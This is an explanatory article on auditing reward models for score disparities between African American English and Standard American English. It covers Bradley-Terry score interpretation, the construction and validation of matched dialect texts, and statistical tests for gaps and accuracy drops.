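# Dialect and demographic disparities in reward-model scores, and how to audit for them

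## What a reward model's score means and what counts as a disparity

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that predicts how much people would prefer that response. Developers use this score to shape other language models, either by training a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers or by keeping only high-scoring answers as training data. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and they call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

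A reward model may give the same advice different scores in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and publishers treat as the norm, and African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Scores can also change when the text is translated or when the user's race or gender is mentioned. Auditors look for such shifts by scoring matched pairs, which are two texts with the same content that differ only in dialect, language or a demographic cue. Scores mean less than their decimal places suggest, and how to interpret a shift depends on what they do mean.

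### From choices to scores

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first benchmark for reward models, describes the usual training procedure. Labelers read a prompt x and, most often, two responses, and pick the one they like better without scoring either. Each choice is recorded as the prompt, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Developers then take a copy of a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r(x, y), and train it to score y⁺ above y⁻.

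The bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points 88 percent. The loss for one labelled pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people made:

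loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

Only one quantity enters this loss, the difference between two scores under the same prompt. Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to every score under prompt x, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

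r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = [ r(x, y⁺) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y⁻) + c(x) ]
= r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss. The constant could be 5 for a question about soup and −40 for a question about tax, and preference data would not reveal it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the standard RLHF objective. A single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning by itself, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

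### Same-prompt and cross-prompt gaps

An audit can measure two kinds of score difference, and the free constant c(x) affects only one of them. A same-prompt gap is the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt, for instance r(x, y_SAE) − r(x, y_AAE) for an answer in the two dialects. Both scores contain c(x), so it cancels, and a gap of one point means the model predicts that people would pick the SAE wording 73 percent of the time.

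A cross-prompt gap is the difference between scores given under two different prompts, and two versions of one prompt count as different. If the user's question changes dialect while the answer y stays fixed, the gap is r(x_SAE, y) − r(x_AAE, y), and the same substitution gives

r′(x_SAE, y) − r′(x_AAE, y) = r(x_SAE, y) − r(x_AAE, y) + c(x_SAE) − c(x_AAE).

The last two terms can take any value, so two reward models with identical losses on every labelled pair could show gaps of +3 and −3 on the same matched prompts. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured such a gap by presenting reasoning problems in SAE and AAE and scoring the same correct answer under both versions. Its null hypothesis was an average gap of zero, which a reward model that scored only meaning would show. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the score responds to the question's dialect. It does not show that the gap predicts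 people's judgments, because the labelers behind a Bradley-Terry model never compared answers to different prompts.

Score differences between prompts may still be meaningful. One network computes all the scores with shared weights, so its offset for each prompt may carry information that the loss does not require. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* with six open reward models. They selected the top 30 percent of a pool of human-rated responses, first by raw score, then after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction does not change rankings within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, whose loss does not constrain the offset.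 The offset therefore carries some information about quality, but it may also track dialect, and an auditor cannot separate the two with preference labels alone.

### What people do with the scores

How much each gap matters depends on how the reward model is used. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, compares each response's score only with those of other responses sampled for the same prompt. As Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, this cancels any shift that applies equally to all responses to a prompt, but a preference among those responses still affects what the policy learns.

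Best-of-n sampling also compares responses within a single prompt. A system generates n answers to a question, scores them and keeps the top one, so c(x) cannot change the choice. A filter with a fixed cut-off instead pools responses to many prompts and keeps those that score above, say, 1.5. Because c(x) raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, a cross-prompt gap between dialects can determine whose conversations end up in the training data.

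The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how newer training recipes supplement preference-based reward models with automatic checks for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. It reports that the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combines such checks with reward models trained on general preferences. The learned score still matters in open-ended conversation because there is no answer key, and this is also where people's ways of writing vary most.

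### Models that double as reward models

Some of the models in published audits never went through reward-model training at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy straight from chosen and rejected responses. Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective, whose best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

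Here π_ref is the reference model from which training starts, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

On this reading, a DPO-trained model gives a response a high score if training made it more probable than it was under the reference model. The term with Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so, like c(x), it cancels when two responses share a prompt. Evaluators leave it out because estimating it takes a lot of computation. Lambert and colleagues compare the log ratios directly, and the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) sums the difference in log-probability token by token. Neither convention distorts same-prompt gaps, but a cross-prompt gap from a DPO model is less reliable because its two scores are missing different, unknown terms.

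A second reason to report DPO models separately is that averaging them with reward models trained as classifiers can hide differences between the two types. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generalized poorly to popular preference test sets and that their performance varied more than that of the classifiers.

### African American English and its names

AAE has its own grammar, which differs systematically from that of SAE. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, examined eight features of AAE. One is copula deletion, the absence of "is" and "are" in the present tense, as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Others are "ain't" as a general negator and the habitual "be". UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* gives the example "She be running", which means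 that she runs often or usually. Rewriting this as "She is running" would change its meaning, so the two sentences would not form a matched pair.

Linguists have studied the variety since the 1960s without settling on one name. Yang uses African American Vernacular English (AAVE). *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) uses African American Language (AAL) as the more recently preferred term, and replaces SAE with White Mainstream English (WME) to highlight how white Americans' speech is treated as neutral. Hofmann and colleagues use SAE to mean "Standardized American English". These labels refer to the same two varieties, although the texts studied range from tweets to the output of rewriting rules.

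### Earlier evidence of dialect bias

Concern about how machines score AAE predates audits of reward models. According to Mire and colleagues, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that racial bias in toxicity detection and labelling made AAE tweets more likely to be judged offensive. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in AAE or SAE and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The models matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials (68.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for SAE speakers). The researchers also found that GPT-3.5, which had human-feedback training, made more favourable statements about African Americans than GPT-3 when the prompt named the group, but showed no significant change in the covert stereotypes that dialect triggered.

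The models in that study are now several generations old, but the pattern has reappeared in later ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the AAE versions less favorably, and the gap grew when a model was given both versions at once, although further tests on other Llama models did not consistently show this growth. The finding may be relevant to reward models because some developers use a language model instead of a person to compare two responses and supply the preference label. The evidence is indirect, however, since the study measured trait ratings rather than reward scores.

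### Four disparities an audit can find

The simplest disparity is a lower score for the same content in a different dialect. To measure it, an auditor scores both members of each matched pair and averages the differences. If only the response changes dialect, the average is a same-prompt gap, which implies a preference probability. If the prompt changes dialect, whether or not the response does too, the average also reflects the free constant in each prompt's scores.

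An audit can also find lower pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the human-preferred response higher. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and accuracies for AAE and SAE can be compared directly, provided that rewriting a text does not change which response people prefer. In an example from Mire and colleagues, the prompt is a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied the number when the texts were in SAE, but scored the answer with the number higher when they were rewritten in AAE.

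Lower scores and lower accuracy need not occur together. Suppose a reward model gives the better answer 3 and the worse one 1 when the prompt is in SAE, but 0 and −2 when the same prompt is in AAE. The AAE scores are three points lower on average, yet the model ranks the answers correctly in both dialects. A cut-off at 0.5 would keep both SAE answers and neither AAE answer. Now suppose a second model gives the same SAE scores, but in AAE it gives the better answer 1 and the worse one 3. Its average scores are the same in both dialects, but its AAE ranking is wrong. An audit that compared only mean scores would flag the first model and pass the second, though the second is clearly worse for reinforcement learning.

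Poor subgroup calibration is harder to spot because accuracy does not detect it. A reward model is calibrated for a group if the preference probabilities it implies match the rates at which people in that group prefer the responses. When one response scores 1.1 points higher than another, the implied probability that people prefer it is 75 percent. If SAE-speaking raters prefer it 75 percent of the time and AAE-speaking raters only 60 percent, the model ranks the responses correctly for both groups but is overconfident for AAE-speaking raters. Multiplying all scores by ten would also leave every ranking unchanged while pushing the implied probabilities towards 0 and 1. A single score is not a probability, so an auditor has to check calibration on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

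The remaining disparity is a preference for answering in the standard dialect. It occurs when a user writes in AAE and an SAE response scores higher than an AAE response with the same content, so r(x_AAE, y_SAE) − r(x_AAE, y_AAE) is positive. Because both responses answer the same prompt, this gap rewards the policy for moving away from the user's dialect. Ordinary language models already lean toward SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that SAE continuations were more predictable than AAE ones for all six models tested, even after AAE text. Results varied more when the models had to choose between continuations. After AAE text, Phi-4 picked SAE 59.9 percent of the time, while Gemma-3 picked AAE 63.4 percent of the time.

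Whether it is a fault to answer an AAE speaker in SAE depends on what users want, which cannot be inferred from the score. Mire and colleagues treat the pattern as evidence that these systems take a white speaker as their default. They also cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. A reward model that favours SAE replies might therefore reflect the preferences of some AAE speakers, or only the habits of labelers who seldom saw AAE. Distinguishing these explanations requires preference labels from AAE speakers for replies in both dialects.

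## Designing the comparison and writing matched texts

To separate these disparities, an auditor needs four versions of each conversation. The prompt can be in SAE or AAE and so can the response, and the auditor scores every combination:

| | Response in SAE | Response in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in SAE** | r(x_SAE, y_SAE) | r(x_SAE, y_AAE) |
| **Prompt in AAE** | r(x_AAE, y_SAE) | r(x_AAE, y_AAE) |

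Two scores in the same row share a prompt, so the free constant c(x) cancels when they are subtracted. The top row shows whether the reward model scores SAE wording higher than AAE wording when the prompt is in SAE, and the bottom row shows the same for a prompt in AAE. Mire and colleagues made both comparisons and described a response as mirroring when it shared the prompt's dialect.

Two scores in the same column share a response but differ in the user's dialect, so the difference between them is a cross-prompt gap, the kind that Yang measured. The diagonal from top left to bottom right compares a conversation wholly in SAE with one wholly in AAE. This comparison changes the dialect of both the prompt and the response and includes both prompts' constants, so it is more useful for auditing a filter than for predicting what a policy will learn.

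Subtracting one row from the other gives a further quantity, the extent to which the reward model adapts to the user:

M = [ r(x_AAE, y_AAE) − r(x_AAE, y_SAE) ] − [ r(x_SAE, y_AAE) − r(x_SAE, y_SAE) ].

M uses scores from two prompts, but each bracket compares two responses to the same prompt, so both constants cancel. Suppose the AAE wording scores 2 points below the SAE wording after an SAE prompt and 1.5 points below it after an AAE prompt. Then M = −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5. The model adapts slightly to an AAE speaker, but training on its scores would still push the policy to answer that speaker in SAE. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row could not distinguish this model from one that ignored the user's dialect.

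Measuring accuracy requires more texts, because the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response all need an AAE version. Comparing the chosen and rejected responses within each dialect gives the model's accuracy for that dialect. The same texts also allow a harder test, which compares the chosen response in AAE with the rejected response in SAE under the same prompt. If the model ranks an item correctly within each dialect but incorrectly in this test, the dialect gap has outweighed the difference in quality.

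### Rewriting by rule

Rules can produce AAE versions of thousands of texts with little effort. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for eleven features of AAE, based on linguists' descriptions. The program labels each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to the other words in the sentence, then makes an edit wherever the conditions for a feature hold. A separate step swaps words and spellings using a list of 1,988 pairs, such as "with" and "wit", which the researchers extracted from tweets and filtered by hand.

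A chatbot might write to a tenant, "The landlord's agent is the person who handles repairs, but she doesn't have a key." Applying five of the grammatical rules in turn gives the following.

| Rule | Condition | Sentence after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped possessive | A possessive ending | The landlord agent is the person who handles repairs, but she doesn't have a key. |
| Copula deletion | "Is" or "are", not negated, where SAE would allow a contraction | The landlord agent the person who handles repairs, but she doesn't have a key. |
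| Relative clause | "Who" or "that" at the start of a relative clause | The landlord agent the person handles repairs, but she doesn't have a key. |
| Inflection | A present-tense verb with a third-person ending | The landlord agent the person handle repairs, but she don't have a key. |
| Negative concord | A negated verb whose object has "a" or "an" | The landlord agent the person handle repairs, but she don't have no key. |

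Each edit follows a feature that linguists have documented, but a speaker would probably not use all five in one written sentence. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the density of features may look exaggerated because they modified the texts as heavily as they could to stress-test systems. Speakers use more or fewer of these features depending on whom they are talking to.

PhonATe, a 2024 tool by Nicholas Deas and others, adds ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Mire and colleagues ran it after the VALUE rules. In their rewrites, "the" sometimes became "deh" and "person" became "pussen", so the tenant example might read "Deh landlord agent deh pussen handle repairs, but she don't have no key."

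For VALUE, three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs to check the quality of such rewrites. A majority accepted at least 91.4 percent of the edits made by each of ten rules. The researchers left out an eleventh rule, which inserts "ass", because annotators found it sensitive. All three annotators accepted between 57.9 and 85.3 percent of the edits, depending on the rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators judged whether the words and their order made sense, which is not quite the same as whether the meaning had survived.

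These are also rates for single edits, but a reward model scores whole responses. A long answer may contain twenty edits. If each is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), which extended the approach to 189 features and 50 English dialects, shows the same problem. The program applies a feature every time if it is obligatory in the dialect, 60 percent of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30 percent of the time if it is rare. These settings come from eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties compiled by linguists. Speakers tested 92 of the rules, and every rule scored above 81 percent. But when speakers checked transformed questions, overall accuracy was 82.7 percent for Chicano English and only 66.1 percent for Indian English, where the program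 makes more edits. The validation for AAE is limited because only one of the 72 annotators spoke its urban variety.

Mire and colleagues cite ratings of PhonATe by AAE-speaking linguistics students, who gave its rewrites of social media texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. The naturalness score is the greater concern for an audit, because a reward model may give a sentence a lower score for sounding unnatural, and the audit would record that as a penalty on AAE.

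Some of the rewrites in Mire and colleagues' audit show both kinds of failure. "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill that request" became "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill no request", which refuses every request instead of one. The negative concord rule should not have changed "that", an error the VALUE paper had already listed. Other rewrites contain "infermation", "uploat" and "tops" for "types", which a reader could easily take for typing mistakes.

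The rewritten texts also scored well below natural AAE when Mire and colleagues ran them through a classifier built from tweets and US census data, which estimates how closely a text resembles the language of different groups. Rewriting raised the average AAE share for chosen responses from 0.06 to only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in AAE. Part of this difference must come from subject matter, because the classifier learned from tweets and the responses are formal chatbot prose. Even so, a response can carry many AAE edits and still look little like the AAE that people post.

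### Texts that speakers wrote

Human rewriting avoids the stacking of rules. For the two human-written corpora in Mire and colleagues' audit, people rewrote real AAE texts in SAE. Sophie Groenwold and others published the larger corpus, which has 2,019 tweets, in 2020. The other, from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* by Deas, Grieser and colleagues, has 346 pairs from six sources, including hip-hop lyrics, linguistic interviews and focus groups on grief in Harlem. Four annotators who speak AAE rewrote these texts, trying to keep the meaning and tone, and the researchers removed any text that had no SAE counterpart. When more than one annotator rewrote a text, their versions were similar (an alpha of 0.80, based on edit distance).

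The direction of rewriting affects how mistakes bias the result. VALUE turns SAE into AAE, so clumsy wording appears in the AAE text and can create or widen a gap against AAE. Human rewriters turned AAE into SAE, so any clumsy wording appears in the SAE text and can hide such a gap. A gap that appears with both kinds of text is much harder to dismiss. Mire and colleagues' results differed between the two.

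Even careful human rewriting can change more than dialect. In Deas and colleagues' corpus, the AAE texts contain an average of 0.33 words from a list of offensive terms, compared with 0.25 in the SAE versions. For the corpus's tweets, the averages are 0.78 and 0.54. A reward model that penalized these terms but was unaffected by grammar would still score the AAE texts lower on average. Whether the terms belong to the dialect or the content is debatable, so an auditor should report the score gap separately for pairs in which both versions contain the same number of them.

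The larger problem is that these corpora contain standalone texts such as tweets, not conversations between a user and a chatbot. Mire and colleagues scored each text as a response to an empty prompt. This technically makes the difference in scores a same-prompt gap, but they note that nobody knows how an empty prompt affects a reward model. The texts also have no chosen and rejected versions, so auditors cannot use them to measure accuracy.

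ReDial, a reasoning benchmark that Fangru Lin and others published in 2025, has prompts that are closer to real use. It pairs SAE and AAE versions of questions with known answers. Yang rebuilt it with 1,200 items: 362 in logic, 313 in programming, 300 in mathematics and 225 in planning. Only the question changes dialect, so the programming answers stay intact, but every comparison is cross-prompt. The subject matter is also narrow, since few people ask a chatbot for help with formal logic puzzles.

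Yang had to repair the benchmark before using it. An automatic replacement had turned a request for a term in the "newman conway sequence" into one about the "newman conway python_function". The benchmark also had 15 duplicate planning items, missing spaces and inconsistent capitals. Errors like these can bias a comparison if they occur in only one version of a pair, so even published pairs are worth checking line by line.

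### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can rewrite prompts and responses on any subject, and usually produces smoother text than rules do. In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three example sentences per dialect from eWAVE and had it rewrite twelve benchmarks into AAE and four other varieties. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 rewrites, and average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7. Language models acting as judges preferred these rewrites to Multi-VALUE's in at least 73.92 percent of cases for every dialect and task. That is weaker evidence, because language models may not judge AAE fairly.

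A language model's rewrite may read smoothly but change the meaning. Deas and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite in AAE a sentence saying that something was "the only thing working" since Red left. ChatGPT wrote that it was "the only thing keepin' me going", which is a different claim. The older models in that study also matched the human versions less closely in AAE than in SAE. Newer models may do better, but an auditor cannot list in advance what a model will change, as they can with rule-based rewriting. The model may also tidy an awkward answer while changing its dialect, which would raise the score for reasons unrelated to AAE.

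Gupta and colleagues also dropped rewrites that stayed too close to the original, using a cut-off of 0.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but in an audit it would remove the lightly marked AAE that many people write and could overstate the gap an ordinary user faces. It would be better to keep such texts and report the gap at several densities of dialect features. Multi-VALUE supports this by letting users adjust how often the features appear.

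All these methods produce more realistic prompts than responses. People write to chatbots in AAE, but the AAE responses in these audits are mostly SAE chatbot prose with edited grammar and spelling, and few systems would produce them. The bottom-right cell of the two-by-two design is therefore the hardest to fill convincingly. The best material would be answers that AAE speakers wrote from scratch for the same prompts, though these would not match the SAE responses word for word.

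### Checking that the content survived

An auditor should remove texts that contain code before rewriting starts, because changing a keyword can break the program and justify a lower score. Mire and colleagues had GPT-4o flag the items containing code in RewardBench, and removing them cut the set from 2,985 items to 1,843. Some parts of the remaining texts should also stay unchanged. In *VALUE*, Ziems and colleagues note that a brand name such as "Reese's Pieces" should keep its possessive ending, and that most of their rules should not apply to idioms. An auditor should leave quotations unchanged as well.

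A common automatic check on meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Yang compared matched pairs this way. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The Multi-VALUE pairs scored above 0.98 in all five dialects, and the human-rewritten tweets scored 0.92.

These averages rule out gross mismatches but little else. When Yang randomly replaced 5 percent of the characters in the SAE versions of the tweets, the similarity to the original was 0.956, higher than for the human rewrites. Human rewriters change whole phrases, so a lower score does not mean their versions are less faithful. Conversely, "I cannot fulfill no request" shares nearly every word with its original and would probably score very well. Auditors can use the embedding check to discard the worst pairs, but people who speak AAE need to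 read a sample of the rest.

Those readers should answer separate questions about grammar, meaning and naturalness. The VALUE annotators disagreed most about whether a sentence was socially acceptable in a given setting, and less about whether it was grammatical, so the researchers added a ten-point scale for social acceptability. One annotator explained that "done cut her off" suggests a speaker who is getting angry, although it states the same fact as "had cut her off". A reward model that scored an angry tone lower would therefore give the "done" version a lower score.

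Accuracy audits rest on a further assumption, that people would still prefer the same response after both have been rewritten. Mire and colleagues carried the original labels over to the AAE texts and list this among their limitations, saying that a limited reading of examples supported it. The assumption can fail if an edit damages the better response more than the worse one. Suppose people's preferences change for a share f of the pairs, and that the reward model agrees with their real preferences at the same rate a in both dialects. Measured against the old labels, its accuracy on AAE would be

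a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = a − f(2a − 1).

With a = 0.80 and f = 0.05, this comes to 0.77. Stale labels on one pair in twenty would make the model look three points worse on AAE when it is equally accurate on both dialects, and the average drop Mire and colleagues found was only four points. To correct for this, auditors can have AAE speakers relabel a random sample of the rewritten pairs and estimate f from the disagreements.

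Length also needs checking, because some reward models favour longer responses. The pairs in Deas and colleagues' corpus have similar word counts, averaging 16.23 in AAE and 16.60 in SAE. But models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and texts with equal word counts can have different token counts. Yang explains that a tokenizer may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces. Across the tokenizers Yang tested, AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions, or about 14 more in a 200-word text. This matters most for DPO models when the score is a sum over tokens, since each extra token adds a term.

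An audit that adjusts for token count should also report the unadjusted gap. If AAE text scores lower because the tokenizer breaks it into more pieces, that is one way the system disadvantages AAE speakers. The unadjusted gap shows the size of the disadvantage, and the adjusted gap helps explain it.

### Controls for odd spelling and rewording

Suppose a response scores 2.0 in SAE and 0.8 in AAE. The gap of 1.2 points might reflect the dialect, but it might also appear for any text with unusual spelling. To find out, the auditor adds typing errors to the SAE response and scores that version under the same prompt. If it gets 1.0, typing errors alone cost a full point, and AAE costs only 0.2 more. In symbols, the part of the gap that the errors do not account for is

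[ r(x, y_SAE) − r(x, y_AAE) ] − [ r(x, y_SAE) − r(x, y_noise) ] = r(x, y_noise) − r(x, y_AAE).

The result depends on how many errors the control contains. A reasonable way to set the number is to match perplexity, which measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. Yang's figures show that this has to be done separately for each corpus:

| Corpus | Perplexity of AAE relative to SAE | Perplexity of SAE with 5 percent of characters replaced, relative to clean SAE |
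|---|---|---|
| Multi-VALUE | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| Human-rewritten tweets | 2.89 | 2.33 |
| ReDial | 1.65 | 1.36 |

Replacing 5 percent of characters almost exactly matches the AAE texts in Multi-VALUE, but is too mild a control for the other two.

Some evidence suggests that noise does not fully explain the gaps. When Yang had language models answer ReDial questions, the AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while no type of typing error or translation lowered it by more than 1.23. This tested question answering, however, and a reward model might behave differently. Yang, like Mire and colleagues, compared reward scores for AAE directly with those for SAE, so it is unclear how much of their gaps typing errors would reproduce.

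Because PhonATe runs after VALUE, an auditor can also separate the effects of grammar and spelling by scoring each response before and after the respelling step. Ziems and colleagues did something similar when they tested how well RoBERTa, an older language model, judged whether film reviews were positive. Its accuracy was 94.6 percent in SAE, 93.2 percent after the grammatical edits and 92.4 percent once the word and spelling swaps were added, so most of the loss came from grammar. If most of a reward gap came from PhonATe's spellings, which its own raters found only moderately natural, the gap would be weak evidence of how the model scores real AAE.

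Any rewording might lower a response's score, because the original is often polished text from a capable chatbot. Adding typing errors does not control for this, so the comparison also needs a neutral paraphrase, an SAE version that changes about as many words as the AAE version does. If a language model wrote the AAE text, the same model should write the paraphrase, so that its style affects both. The score gap between the paraphrase and the AAE version then estimates the effect of dialect more fairly than the gap between the original and the AAE version.

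If a control text with typing errors scores as low as the AAE text, the interpretation depends on where the AAE text came from. If rules generated it, the gap may be an artefact of the spelling, and the auditor should repeat the test with better texts. If an AAE speaker wrote it, the reward model scores that person's ordinary writing as low as a text full of mistakes. In that case, the control helps explain the disparity but gives no reason to discount it.

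## Measuring the gap and testing whether it is real

Once the texts have passed these checks, the auditor scores both versions of every item. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so rerunning it adds no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of items, since a different set of prompts would have produced a somewhat different gap.

### The mean gap and its confidence interval

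For item i, let Dᵢ be the score of the SAE version minus the score of the AAE version. The estimated gap is the average of these differences, D̄. If s is their standard deviation and n the number of items, then

standard error = s / √n, and 95 percent confidence interval = D̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing one reward model's scores on two versions of a text.

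In an invented audit of 1,000 response pairs, each answering a different prompt, the mean gap is 0.24 points in favour of SAE. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.038 and the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.31. If the scores in each dialect have a standard deviation of 2, an auditor who ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of scores as independent would get a standard error of √(4/1000 + 4/1000), or 0.089, and an interval from 0.06 to 0.42. Pairing narrows the interval because a good answer tends to score well in both dialects, and subtracting one score from the other removes what they share.

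A few extreme differences can make the formula unreliable in a small sample. A permutation test avoids this. If dialect made no difference, each Dᵢ would be as likely to be negative as positive. The auditor therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this test and most of the others in this section.

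### Effect sizes and the choice of standard deviation

Reward models use different scales, so a gap of 0.24 may be large for one and trivial for another. Yang tested ten reward models on 1,200 problems each. One model's average gap of 0.01 was statistically significant, while another's gap of −0.03 was not. When the same ten models scored single words and word pieces, the standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.06 to 3.97.

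Cohen's d puts gaps on a common scale by dividing them by a standard deviation, but researchers use the name for several formulas. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, writes d_z for the version that uses the standard deviation of the paired differences:

d_z = D̄ / s = t / √n,

where t is the gap divided by its standard error. The invented audit has a d_z of 0.24/1.2, or 0.20. For Yang's two models, t was 4.72 and −0.31, so d_z was about 0.14 and −0.01. The model with the smaller raw gap had by far the larger effect.

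Another version, d_av, divides by the average standard deviation of the scores in the two dialects. In the invented audit this is 0.24/2, or 0.12. If both dialects have the same standard deviation and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the two versions are related by

d_av = d_z × √(2(1 − ρ)).

Here ρ is 0.82. At a correlation of 0.9, d_z would be more than twice d_av.

The two figures can differ greatly. A model that took almost exactly 0.05 points off every AAE text would have a very large d_z, because the penalty hardly varies, but a tiny d_av if its scores ranged over several points. An audit should report both and state which standard deviation each one uses. Mire and colleagues give Cohen's d for their paired tests without saying which version they used, so their values are hard to compare with those from other studies. The usual labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8)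 are little help, since Lakens calls them arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a great deal.

### From a gap to a win probability

A same-prompt gap has a more direct interpretation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.24 points means that people would choose the SAE response with probability

σ(0.24) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.24)) ≈ 0.56.

This is the model's prediction, and only a calibration check can show whether people really choose that way.

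With many pairs, the auditor should convert each gap to a win probability before averaging. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs have no gap and the other 100 have a gap of 2.4. The mean gap is 0.24, but the average win probability for SAE is 54 percent, because the sigmoid flattens at large gaps. The share of pairs in which the SAE version scores higher is also worth reporting. If every pair had a gap of 0.24, the predicted preference for SAE would be 56 percent, yet a system that kept the higher-scoring response would choose SAE every time.

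Converting a score difference to a win probability requires scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, which a model trained to predict ratings instead of choices may not produce. For a DPO model, the auditor must multiply the difference in log ratios by β, the strength of the penalty used in training. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.24 becomes 0.024, and the win probability falls to about 51 percent.

A score gap between different prompts cannot be converted into a win probability, because each prompt's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant, which could give the gap any value. Such a gap is better reported in standard deviations, or as a change in the share of responses that pass a given cut-off.

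The adaptation measure M needs similar care, although its constants cancel. In the earlier example, with M at 0.5, the model predicts that people would choose the AAE wording 12 percent of the time after an SAE prompt and 18 percent after an AAE prompt. Applying the sigmoid to M gives 62 percent, which does not correspond to any choice probability.

### Testing a drop in accuracy

Accuracy needs a different test because each item is either right or wrong. Here is an invented result for 1,000 items:

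| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in SAE** | 730 | 90 |
| **Wrong in SAE** | 50 | 130 |

The model is right on 820 items in SAE and 780 in AAE, a drop of four points. McNemar's test ignores the 860 items with the same outcome in both dialects, since they reveal nothing about the difference. If dialect had no effect on accuracy, the remaining 140 should split about evenly. The test statistic is

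(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1600 / 140 ≈ 11.4.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 7 times in 10,000, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to which items the auditor happened to pick. The 95 percent interval for the drop is about 1.7 to 6.3 points. The drop could still come from faulty rewrites or stale preference labels, which no significance test can detect.

The same four-point drop in accuracy is weaker evidence when dialect changes the outcome on more items. If 190 items were right only in SAE and 150 only in AAE, the statistic would be 1600/340, or 4.7, with a p-value of 0.03. Auditors should therefore publish both counts. Their sum also gives the share of items on which dialect changes the outcome in either direction, which here is 34 percent instead of 14.

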